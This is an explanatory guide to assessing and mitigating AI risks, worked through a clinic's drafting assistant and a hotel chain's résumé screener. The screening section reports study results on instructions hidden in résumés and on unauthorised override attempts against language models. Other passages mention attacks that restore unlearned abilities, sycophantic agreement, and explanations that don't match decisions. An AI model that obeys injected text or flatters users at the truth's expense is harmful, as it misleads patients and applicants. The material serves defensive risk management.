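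A frontier developer cannot convene a panel that speaks for everyone at risk, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm nearly everyone, and most of those people have never used its product. This is a reason for a public authority to set the maximum acceptable risk, since it has to answer to people who are not customers. But a regulator may know less about the technology than the companies do, and may take years to agree on a figure while the models change every few months. Until an authority sets a limit, a developer can publish its risk tolerance, its reasons and the range of its estimates, so that the people who could be harmed can at least see what risk it has accepted on their behalf.

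## Which mitigations apply at each stage of an AI system's life?

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives four options for a risk that exceeds an organisation's tolerance: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The clinic could avoid sending outdated doses by never letting the assistant draft replies about medication. It could reduce the risk by having the assistant fetch the current prescription, or transfer the cost of an injury to an insurer or the vendor. It could also accept the risk and change nothing.

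Only avoiding or reducing the risk makes a patient less likely to take the wrong dose. Ziosi and colleagues exclude transfer and acceptance from their definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm. Both are still useful, since some risk remains after every control and an injured patient may need compensation. But anyone who marks a risk as "treated" in the register should also record how it was treated. Even avoidance can move a risk elsewhere, because some patients will guess the dose if they have to wait three days for a handwritten reply to their question.

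### The order of preference

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the product to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. If that cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last and must not substitute for the other two. The measures are ranked this way because built-in measures tend to keep working, while guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

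For the clinic, fetching the live prescription is a design change, because the old dose no longer reaches the draft. A filter that blocks any draft whose dose differs from the live record is a guard. A line in the staff handbook about checking doses is information. A clinician who reviews drafts is also a guard, but their performance varies with the time of day and the length of the queue.

The order is harder to apply inside a language model. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI controls by depth, from training data to the model, the surrounding system, and the wider ecosystem of documentation and incident reports. They cite early evidence that removing dangerous material from the training data, which resembles safe design, can prevent a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A deployer can usually make a more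 dependable design change by limiting what the model can read and do.

Organisations looking for ideas can use *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 831 mitigations from 13 documents, sorted into four categories and 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, while staged deployment has only eight, from five of the documents. The catalogue does not rate the mitigations' effectiveness or cost, and many entries do not specify which risk they address. Most of the documents concern developers of the most capable models, so less of the catalogue will apply to a clinic. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool MIT has since released for exploring the mitigations alongside its data on risks and incidents.

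### Design: limiting purpose and autonomy

At the design stage, an organisation can still change what a system is for and how much it does without human involvement. Limiting these addresses uses that nobody assessed and errors that take effect before anyone notices them. The clinic might have the software pass any question outside the assistant's intended use to a nurse, let the assistant read records but not change them, and give it no way to send messages.

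Testers can check these limits by trying to break them, for example by describing a new symptom and seeing whether the message goes to a nurse. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar checks, including whether a human operator can take control of the system at any time.

Limits often fail because they exist only in the model's instructions. A prompt telling the model not to discuss new symptoms is weaker than it looks, since the model may not follow it. But an assistant without permission to send messages cannot send one, whatever a patient writes. Limits also weaken when a manager allows a fourth type of question because the first three went well.

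### Data and training

Data controls address information that is missing, outdated or skewed. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to document where the data for each use came from, how they prepared it and what quality it needs. This covers both the model's training data and the data it reads in use. For the clinic's assistant, the most important fact about the medication list is when it was last copied.

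For the retailer's ranking software, a provenance check would show that the training data consists of past managers' decisions. A representativeness check would count the applicants with career breaks, but the result could easily be misleading. Even if the data contains these applicants in the right proportion, the software might learn to reject them because the managers did. Deleting the career-break field may not help, since the dates of each job reveal the gap. The retailer should therefore test the repaired software with pairs of applications that differ only in whether they show a career break.

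Filtering training data is harder for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is expensive and error-prone, can lower the quality of the data, and has to work across the many languages on the internet.

During training, developers also shape a model's behaviour, usually with feedback or examples from people or other AI systems. This reduces harmful answers, but because people tend to reward answers they like, it can also make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. If a patient writes that doubling the dose is surely fine, a sycophantic assistant may draft a reply that agrees.

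Another technique, machine unlearning, is meant to remove a dangerous ability after training. Ziosi and colleagues find that it suppresses the ability in most situations, but that determined users can bring the ability back. They also cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers should therefore test their training measures by attacking the model, and repeat the attacks after any further training. The tests should include less common languages, in which models tend to be less safe.

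Most tests of model behaviour cover short exchanges, so they can miss harm that builds up slowly. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, his conversations with ChatGPT showed that it had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, over months and across many separate chats.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test determines whether a system is good enough to use. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to define their acceptance criteria, request the vendor's test methods and results, and get a documented authorisation from the person accountable for the system. The tests are most useful when each one corresponds to an entry in the risk register. The clinic's might look like this (all its figures in this section are again invented):

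| Entry in the risk register | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Draft states an outdated dose | Change 200 test prescriptions after the nightly copy, then ask about each | No more than 10 drafts give the old dose |
| Draft reveals another patient's drugs | Create 50 pairs of test patients with the same name | No draft mixes them up |
| Link to the records system fails | Disconnect it during a simulated shift | No draft states a dose |

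Deliberately breaking part of a system, as in the last row, is an established way to test resilience. Buscemi and colleagues call this chaos engineering. The clinic should not try it on live records. The tutorial *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing message-drafting tools in an isolated copy of the inbox, where a mistake cannot harm a patient or damage the data.

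Tests based on the register don't cover hazards missing from it. If nobody thought of patients with the same name, nobody will create the 50 pairs. Ziosi and colleagues add that red teaming regularly misses failures that appear after release. An organisation can also undermine its tests by lowering a pass mark as the launch date approaches, so the register should record when each mark was set and who changed it.

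### Release: stages, access limits and filters

A staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. The clinic could start with only two clinicians and questions about appointments, then add prescriptions if a month passes without a serious error. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers of general-purpose models use staged release or structured access. Frontier developers tie some access limits to capability thresholds.

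A pilot can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 draft in 2,000, a pilot of 1,000 drafts has only a 39% chance of containing an example. The clinicians who volunteer for a pilot may also read drafts more carefully than their colleagues. The clinic should therefore keep looking for errors after each expansion, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop the rollout.

Access limits address misuse by people who are not authorised to use the tool, such as a receptionist who borrows a clinician's login. The clinic can test these limits with unauthorised accounts and check the logs for a login active in two rooms at once. The limits usually fail for ordinary reasons, such as staff sharing a password to save time.

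Input filters look for dangerous requests or hidden instructions, and output filters look for dangerous drafts. Testers have to run both harmful and ordinary messages through them, because a filter can block too little or too much. Suppose 2% of 50,000 drafts a year are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 900 dangerous drafts and 2,450 sound ones. Nearly three in four warnings will be false, and clinicians may start dismissing them unread.

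### Human review and over-reliance

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. An organisation can combine them according to the stakes. In the clinic, a clinician might approve every reply about medication, a receptionist might monitor replies about appointments, and the manager might review monthly error rates. The manager's review takes the least time, but the manager would discover a wrong dose weeks after the patient took it.

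All three positions are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A clinician makes an error of commission by approving an outdated dose, and an error of omission by overlooking the chest pain in a patient's message because the draft did not mention it.

Even specialists can follow wrong advice at a high rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

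| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and an error rate of 12 in 40 would be high for a real product, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

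Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given advice with serious errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

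Other studies are less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. In the hospital trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had help from a chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the comparison might not reveal an occasional wrong dose.

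People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of participants from the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

Studies suggest that underuse is also common with AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from logs that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similarly low use in other live pilots, where clinicians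 edited nearly every draft they sent. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that editing drafts may take doctors longer than writing replies themselves.

So the clinic should not assume that its clinicians will approve everything. But usage figures don't show how many errors the drafts that staff sent contained, and the New York logs date from 2023 and 2024. Clinicians may read less closely as drafts improve. Removing the reviewer is not yet reasonable, because *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, found no evidence to support sending them to patients without supervision.

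#### Making review work

Asking the AI system to explain itself can make over-reliance worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the clinic, displaying the current prescription beside the draft, so that a clinician can compare them at a glance, would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why the dose is suitable.

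Correcting an error also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving a draft on the clinic's review screen takes one click and fixing it takes six, tired clinicians will approve more bad drafts.

Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. A clinician could write down the dose before opening the AI's draft. This reduces over-reliance but takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save, so the clinic might reserve it for high-risk drugs.

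Warnings can help if they are specific. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on three other language models' judgements. That group scored significantly higher. Because this group saw both kinds of information together, the trial cannot show which one mattered.

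An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose the clinic mixes 40 faulty drafts with 360 sound ones and blocks the faulty ones from going out. If clinicians catch 28 of the 40, their detection rate is 70%. The clinic should also count how many sound drafts they discard or needlessly rewrite. If a stern email raises detection to 90% but leads clinicians to rewrite half of the sound drafts, safety improves but the clinic loses much of the benefit of having an assistant. Reviewers also need enough time, and a target of 30 replies an hour leaves two minutes for each.

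### Layers of controls

Every control sometimes fails, so organisations use several. Suppose the clinic checks each draft with an output filter, a second language model and a clinician, and each stops 90% of dangerous drafts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of dangerous drafts get past all three. If all three miss the same drafts, 10% get through, the same as with one control.

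Real controls usually fall in between. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous drafts when some get past every control for a shared reason and the controls fail independently on the rest. In every row, each control still stops 90% of the drafts.

| Drafts that defeat all three controls for a shared reason | Dangerous drafts that reach patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 |
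| 100 | 100 |

Even a small shared weakness accounts for nearly all the harm. An outdated dose could easily be such a weakness. If the filter and the second model both compare the draft with the nightly copy, both will pass it, and the clinician will see a dose that looks normal. Adding a third model that reads the same copy would not help, but checking the live record would, because it is a different source of information.

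People and AI systems can also find the same cases hard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and were shown the model's two best answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, where human correction was most needed, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

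Adding one mitigation can make another less effective. Suppose a new filter stops half of the drafts with outdated doses, but clinicians trust it and approve 60% of the rest instead of 30%. The share of these drafts that reaches patients is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, the same as without the filter.

To find out how the layers perform together, the clinic has to send the same faulty drafts through all of them and count how many get through uncaught. It would need to test about 3,000 faulty drafts, with every one caught, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% get through. Few clinics will test that many, so most should treat very low combined failure rates as guesses.

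### Monitoring, complaints and incidents

Once a system is in use, monitoring addresses faults that testing missed and changes that happen after testing. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for performance measures that match the identified risks. For the clinic, these would include the proportion of doses that clinicians correct and the age of the medication data behind each draft. Staff can check the monitoring by introducing a known fault and timing how long someone takes to respond.

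Ziosi and colleagues stress that the value of monitoring depends on whether warnings lead to timely intervention, such as human review or a return to an earlier version of the system. They also cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Each alert therefore needs a named person responsible for acting on it and a deadline for doing so.

Complaints reveal harm that performance measures miss. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to let affected people challenge a system's use and decisions, and to ensure that staff who read complaints can start the redress process. The usual weakness, as with interviews, is that patients who do not know about the assistant will not complain about it. The clinic can test its complaints process by submitting a mock complaint and following it through.

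Incident response limits the damage after a control fails. If a reply gives a patient an outdated dose, the clinic should contact her, stop the assistant from drafting replies about medication, and search for other patients who got replies after a prescription change. A rollback to an earlier version may fix a fault that came with an update, but not if the earlier version has the same fault or the vendor no longer supports it. The clinic should therefore rehearse both a rollback and working for a day without the assistant.

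### Retirement

Switching a system off creates its own hazards, because people may depend on it and its data and connections may remain afterwards. Most mitigation lists include little about this stage, and none of the 23 subcategories that Saeri and colleagues use is devoted to it.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to decide in advance what would justify ending a system's use and who would oversee the process. They should assess the effects on users and connected systems, set a timetable, and decide which data to return, delete or keep as records. They should also tell the people affected and provide another way of doing any critical work.

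For the clinic, this would mean checking that clinicians can handle the full message queue by hand, deleting the nightly copies, and closing the vendor's access to patient records. It should keep the logs that show which replies the assistant drafted, because an injury may come to light later. The nightly copy can keep running after the button disappears from the review screen and the retirement looks complete. A test login with the vendor's old credentials would show whether the connection is closed.

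### Residual risk and reassessment

After adding controls, the organisation has to estimate the risk again, because the controls may work less well than planned. The clinic expected live prescriptions to reduce the chance of an old dose in a draft from 0.9 to 0.05, and injuries from 0.54 a year to 0.03. Suppose it then finds that the live link is slow in the mornings, when the assistant reverts to the nightly copy without notifying anyone. The measured chance of an old dose is 0.12, which gives about 0.07 injuries a year. If clinicians also trust the new system more and approve 60% of the faulty drafts instead of 30%, the estimate doubles to about 0.14 injuries a year.

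That is about a quarter of the original risk, but nearly five times what the clinic expected. The clinic could reduce the risk further by having the assistant leave out the dose whenever the link fails. That control could create a new risk, so the clinic should also check whether patients stop taking their medicine when the reply omits the dose. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the choices listed by Ziosi and colleagues are to add more controls, halt deployment or withdraw the system.

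An estimate of residual risk is valid only for the system and conditions that the organisation assessed. These events should trigger a new assessment:

| Event | Example in the clinic | What to reassess first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed use | The assistant starts answering questions about new symptoms | The scope, the hazards and the people affected |
| Changed model | The vendor replaces the language model | The acceptance tests and the planted-error test |
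| Changed data or connections | The clinic moves to a new records system | Data checks and what happens when the link fails |
| Changed working conditions | The target rises from 20 replies an hour to 30 | The performance of human review |
| Incident or near miss | A patient receives an outdated dose | Every control that should have stopped it, and the estimated likelihood |

A change to the model is as easy to overlook as a change in its use, because the screen may look the same. According to the review of AI-written clinic letters, a model's performance may change unpredictably after an update. The clinic therefore needs the vendor to notify it of updates, and it should rerun its acceptance tests before clinicians use the new version.

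The clinic should also revise its risk estimates after an incident. If it estimated 0.03 injuries a year and one occurs in the first month, that could be bad luck, but it is much more likely that the estimate was wrong. Gradual changes, such as clinicians reading a little faster each month, may never cause an event that anyone notices, so the clinic also needs a fixed date for the next review.

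## How does an organisation assess an AI system it bought? A worked example

Most organisations that use AI buy it as a product from one company, which has often built it on a language model from another. The buyer follows the same assessment steps as a developer, but other companies hold much of the information it needs.

Suppose an Australian hotel chain gets 10,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that reads them and picks the applicants its recruiters will interview. The supplier built the tool on another company's large language model. Of the 10,000 applicants, 2,000 belong to an ethnic minority whose members already have trouble finding work. The chain knows this because applicants answer a question about their background, which it stores separately from their applications. (The chain and its figures are invented for illustration. Figures credited to a study are real.)

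### Triage, scope and stakeholders

The chain answers "yes" to six of the National AI Centre's seven screening questions. The tool handles personal information, rejects too many people for a recruiter to check, affects an ethnic minority, operates in an area that discrimination law regulates, makes decisions that applicants can't easily contest, and relies on a general-purpose model. The chain answers "no" to the question about dealing directly with users, because applicants never converse with the tool. The proposal therefore goes to the governance committee before anyone signs a contract.

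The chain's marketing team already uses the same language model and has assessed it, but that assessment doesn't cover hiring. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives the example of ChatGPT, which carries different risks when it drafts marketing emails than when it assesses job applications. The Centre also wants organisations to register AI embedded in human resources software. A routine update could add a shortlisting feature that nobody decided to buy.

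The scope document limits the tool to outside applicants for reception, kitchen and housekeeping jobs, and to the written requirements for each job. It also lists foreseeable misuse. A hotel manager might ask the tool to waive a requirement for a friend, or an applicant might hide an instruction to the AI in a résumé.

Both kinds of misuse can work. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. With weak controls, attempts by unauthorised staff to override a decision succeeded about 65% of the time, and instructions hidden in résumés worked about 96% of the time. Telling the model who had permission to do what, and marking the résumé text as separate from its instructions, cut these rates to as little as 1% and under 6% respectively. The improvement varied between models, so the chain can't assume that its tool would do as well.

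Those affected include applicants, recruiters, hotel managers and a community job service that helps members of the minority apply for work. The chain consults the job service, whose staff point out that many of their clients have worked in hotels overseas and that the tool may not recognise this as relevant experience. The chain can now test whether this is a cause of bias.

### What the buyer needs from the supplier

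The Centre's plain-language advice to buyers is "Ask for proof" that the developer or supplier has tested the system properly. The chain's requests are more specific:

| Information | Why the chain needs it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and uses the supplier advises against | A tool that works for office jobs may not suit kitchen jobs |
| Test methods, and results for each group of applicants | A good average can hide a poor result for one group |
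| Known limits | The tool may misread overseas qualifications or unusual layouts |
| The name and version of every model in the tool | The chain can watch for reports of problems with those models |
| Notice of changes | Test results may not apply to a new version |

Three kinds of document contain most of this information. A model card describes a model's intended uses and performance. A system card covers the larger system around a model, including its safeguards and the results of risk assessments. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as models and training datasets, with their origins and licences. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares a model card to the nutrition label on a food packet and a bill of materials to the list of ingredients.

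Bills of materials for AI are still developing. Two established formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for machine-learning models. A community group under the US cybersecurity agency CISA is working out which further fields AI needs. A British project called TAIBOM aims to cover the whole supply chain, but when Sheh and Geappen surveyed it in 2025, it handled only a single neural network.

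These documents probably won't show how often the tool shortlists minority applicants for the chain's jobs, which is the figure the chain most needs. The model's developer doesn't know that anyone is using the model to hire cleaners in Australia. The supplier can test the tool, but the chain writes the job requirements, which affect who is shortlisted. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, rules and permissions. A supplier's claim that its model is "bias-tested" covers only part of that system.

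Each company can also assume that another has checked for bias. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks the parties to document who is responsible for monitoring performance, for human oversight, and for handling faults and contested outcomes. The chain might agree that the supplier will test each new version, the chain's staff will test the tool with their job requirements, and the chain's head of recruitment will answer complaints. The Centre also asks deployers to report faults and unexpected bias to developers.

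Few buyers seem to check what suppliers tell them. Nexacu's *The AI risk assessment template* cites a 2025 survey for the National AI Centre in which 94% of Australian organisations reported having AI standards or guidelines, but only 21% assessed suppliers' claims about their AI models. These figures are second-hand, from a company that offers AI training, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

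### What a contract can secure

A supplier has the most reason to answer questions before the buyer signs. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises organisations to specify in supplier contracts what information they need and when the supplier must update it. The earlier *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) included procurement guidance with its guardrails so that buyers could hold suppliers to the guardrails by contract. When the Centre consulted on the new version, businesses asked for more help with buying AI.

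The chain could ask for these terms:

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes a model, and keeps the old version available for another 60.
- The chain may run its own tests and share the results with its advisers.
- The tool doesn't switch to a different model without telling the user.
- The supplier reports incidents at other customers that could affect the chain.
- The supplier keeps records of each decision for long enough to investigate a complaint.

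The third term comes from Sheh and Geappen's example of a hospital chatbot that might normally use a medical model but silently switch to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. Similarly, the hotel chain's system might use a different model for people who apply while its usual one is unavailable.

A contract can't make a supplier disclose information it doesn't have. According to Sheh and Geappen, most developers of large general-purpose models take a "trust us" approach and reveal little about their own sources, so the supplier may know barely more than the chain does. A small buyer may also have to accept standard terms.

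The chain also cannot sign away its duties to applicants, although the supplier may agree to cover the chain's legal costs. Suppliers can face claims too. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated.

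### How biased are AI résumé screeners?

Researchers usually measure this bias with pairs of applications that differ only in cues to the applicant's identity, such as the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 such pairs for real entry-level jobs in the United States. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women over men.

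Other studies have reached different results with different methods. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name in any of their four models, whether the names signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models, several of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The work history, education and skills were identical, but every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%, a difference that a test of shortlisting alone would have missed.

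Names, titles and pronouns explained only part of the salary gap. The rest came from descriptions that the researchers had varied by gender, such as "technical lead" for the men and "people manager" for the women. Hiding names would therefore have left some of the gap in place. Telling a model to be fair may not work either. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

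The direction and size of the bias depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the kind of answer requested, so the chain has to test its own tool rather than look up a figure. Manual screening can be biased too. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US companies, in which the contact rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with White names than for those with Black names. The chain should make the same calculations for its recruiters' past shortlists, since assessments under the Australian guidance include the consequence of not deploying a system.

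### The estimate and two ways to judge it

Before using the tool on anyone, the chain checks that privacy law allows a trial on past applications, then runs last year's 10,000 through the tool in a test account. The tool shortlists 180 of the 2,000 minority applicants (9%) and 960 of the 8,000 others (12%). At 12%, it would have shortlisted 240 minority applicants, so about 60 a year would lose a place on the shortlist.

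This gap is as large as the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured, though in the opposite direction. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the chain is comparing real applicants, who differ in more than their names, so some of the gap could reflect relevant qualifications and some could come from requirements the chain wrote itself. The chain therefore also needs a paired test, with the same application under different names and with overseas hotel experience swapped for local experience.

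To judge the result, the chain first divides one rate by the other, which gives 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. American employers have long compared this ratio with the four-fifths rule, which appears in guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). US agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection method disadvantages the group. At 75%, the tool fails this test. The rule has no legal force in Australia, but it gives the chain a familiar benchmark.

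The rule's future in the United States is uncertain. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines conflict with US employment discrimination law, and the federal personnel office has removed them from its own rules, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

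Because the rule uses a ratio, it can also miss the same harm when shortlisting rates are higher. If the tool had shortlisted 57% of minority applicants and 60% of the others, the same 60 people would lose a place, but the ratio would be 0.95 and the tool would pass easily.

For its second criterion, the chain's committee decided before the test to tolerate at most 20 lost places a year, though staying under that limit would not make any discrimination lawful. The tool fails this criterion too, with 60 lost places a year.

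A short risk register records this result and the other main risks:

| Risk | Estimate before controls | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool shortlists minority applicants less often | 60 lost places a year | Hide identity cues, score each requirement, reread near misses | Head of recruitment |
| An applicant hides instructions in a résumé | Unknown until tested | Separate résumé text from instructions | IT security manager |
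| A hotel manager gets the tool to waive a requirement | Unknown until tested | Let only authorised administrators approve exceptions | Head of human resources |
| The tool's reasons do not match its decisions | Unknown until tested | Have recruiters write the reasons for rejection | Head of recruitment |
| The supplier changes the model | At least once a year | Get notice and retest before switching | Procurement manager |

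The fourth entry comes from another finding by Roy and colleagues, that the reasons language models give often don't match their decisions. An applicant who asks why she was rejected could get a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with the result.

### Controls, residual risk and sign-off

The chain adds three controls and reruns the applications after each one. First, it hides names, titles, pronouns and memberships that reveal ethnicity. Next, it has the tool score applications on each job requirement separately instead of giving one overall yes or no, and count overseas hotel work as experience. Finally, recruiters reread the applications that narrowly missed the shortlist, without seeing the tool's result.

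| Controls in place | Minority applicants shortlisted | Ratio | Places lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 0.75 | 60 |
| Identity cues hidden | 9.6% | 0.80 | 48 |
| Requirements also scored separately | 10.8% | 0.90 | 24 |
| Near misses also reread | 11.4% | 0.95 | 12 |

For simplicity, the rate for other applicants stays at 12% throughout, although real controls would probably change it a little.

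If the chain had aimed only to meet the four-fifths rule, it could have stopped after the first control, when the ratio was exactly 0.80. But 48 people a year would still have lost a place. The recruiters reread applications without seeing the tool's result because biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions in a résumé-screening experiment that Roy and colleagues cite.

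Lowering the pass mark for minority applicants until the rates match would be quick, but it would leave the cause in place and treat people differently because of their ethnicity, which may itself be unlawful. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that a screener that favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

The best estimate of the residual risk is about 12 lost places a year. Even with 10,000 applications, chance differences between applicants mean the true figure could plausibly lie between zero and about 43. The committee applies its limit of 20 to the best estimate, on the condition that the chain repeats the calculation every six months.

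The head of human resources signs a page that lists the tool's version, the three controls, the residual risk and its range, and the events that would cancel the approval. This page is the documented authorisation that the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for. She also checks whether the tool falls under new Australian privacy provisions on automated decisions, which apply from 10 December 2026.

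### The supplier updates the model

Eight months later, the supplier gives notice that it will replace the language model. Such a change can easily alter the bias. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the 2023 model favoured White names, a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap.

The chain runs the same 10,000 applications through the new version with all three controls in place. The rate for other applicants is still 12%, but the rate for minority applicants falls from 11.4% to 10%. The ratio is now 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The number of lost places is 40, twice the chain's limit.

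The supplier's account manager can correctly say that the new version meets a recognised benchmark, but it also exceeds the chain's tolerance, as the head of recruitment can point out. They agree on every figure, so the outcome depends on which criterion the chain applies.

The four-fifths rule gives the supplier less support than it seems to. Under the EEOC guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. If the tool were equally likely to shortlist people from either group, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. The gap also matters in practice, because it means forty people lose a chance of work each year.

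A count can mislead too. If the minority had only 500 applicants, the gap between rates of 9% and 12% would deprive 15 people of a place. That is within the chain's limit of 20, although each minority applicant would face the same disadvantage as before. The chain should therefore apply both criteria and stop if the system fails either one. It keeps the old version for the 60 days the contract allows, asks the supplier to investigate, and will return to manual screening if the next version also fails.

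Without notice of the change, the chain would have had to find the problem in live results. At its normal volume of applications, it would have needed about seven months of data to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. By then, about 25 people would have lost a place.

### When the supplier will not say

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's developer guidance asks developers to share as much as possible while protecting commercially sensitive information, so a reluctant supplier may refuse to share its test results on the grounds that they are sensitive. The chain can then ask for less. A supplier that won't disclose its training data might still name the model, summarise its test results by group, or show the results to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

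If the supplier still refuses, the chain can rerun old applications and swap names, which requires no knowledge of how the tool works. These tests can measure a gap and suggest its cause, but they can't show what will change next month. To detect unannounced updates, the chain could submit the same 200 applications every week and compare the scores. It would have to submit each one several times, because the scores can vary from run to run.

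The chain should record each unanswered question in its risk register as an unknown, with an owner and a deadline. It can also limit the damage by using the tool only to decide the order in which a recruiter reads the applications, with every application still being read. This would save less time, and the recruiter might be more tired when reading the last applications.

The chain should abandon the purchase if the supplier allows no testing and gives no notice of changes, because it could not estimate the risk or know how long an estimate would remain valid. A competitor may be more open. The EEOC guidelines also support comparing products, since an employer choosing between two equally valid selection methods should use the one with less adverse impact.

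### Open-weight models

Some users have no supplier to ask. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numerical values that make up the trained model. If the chain's IT department built its own shortlisting tool on such a model, the chain might have no contract, no support line and no notice of newly discovered faults. It would also become the system's developer, so it would have to do the testing and documentation it had expected from a supplier.

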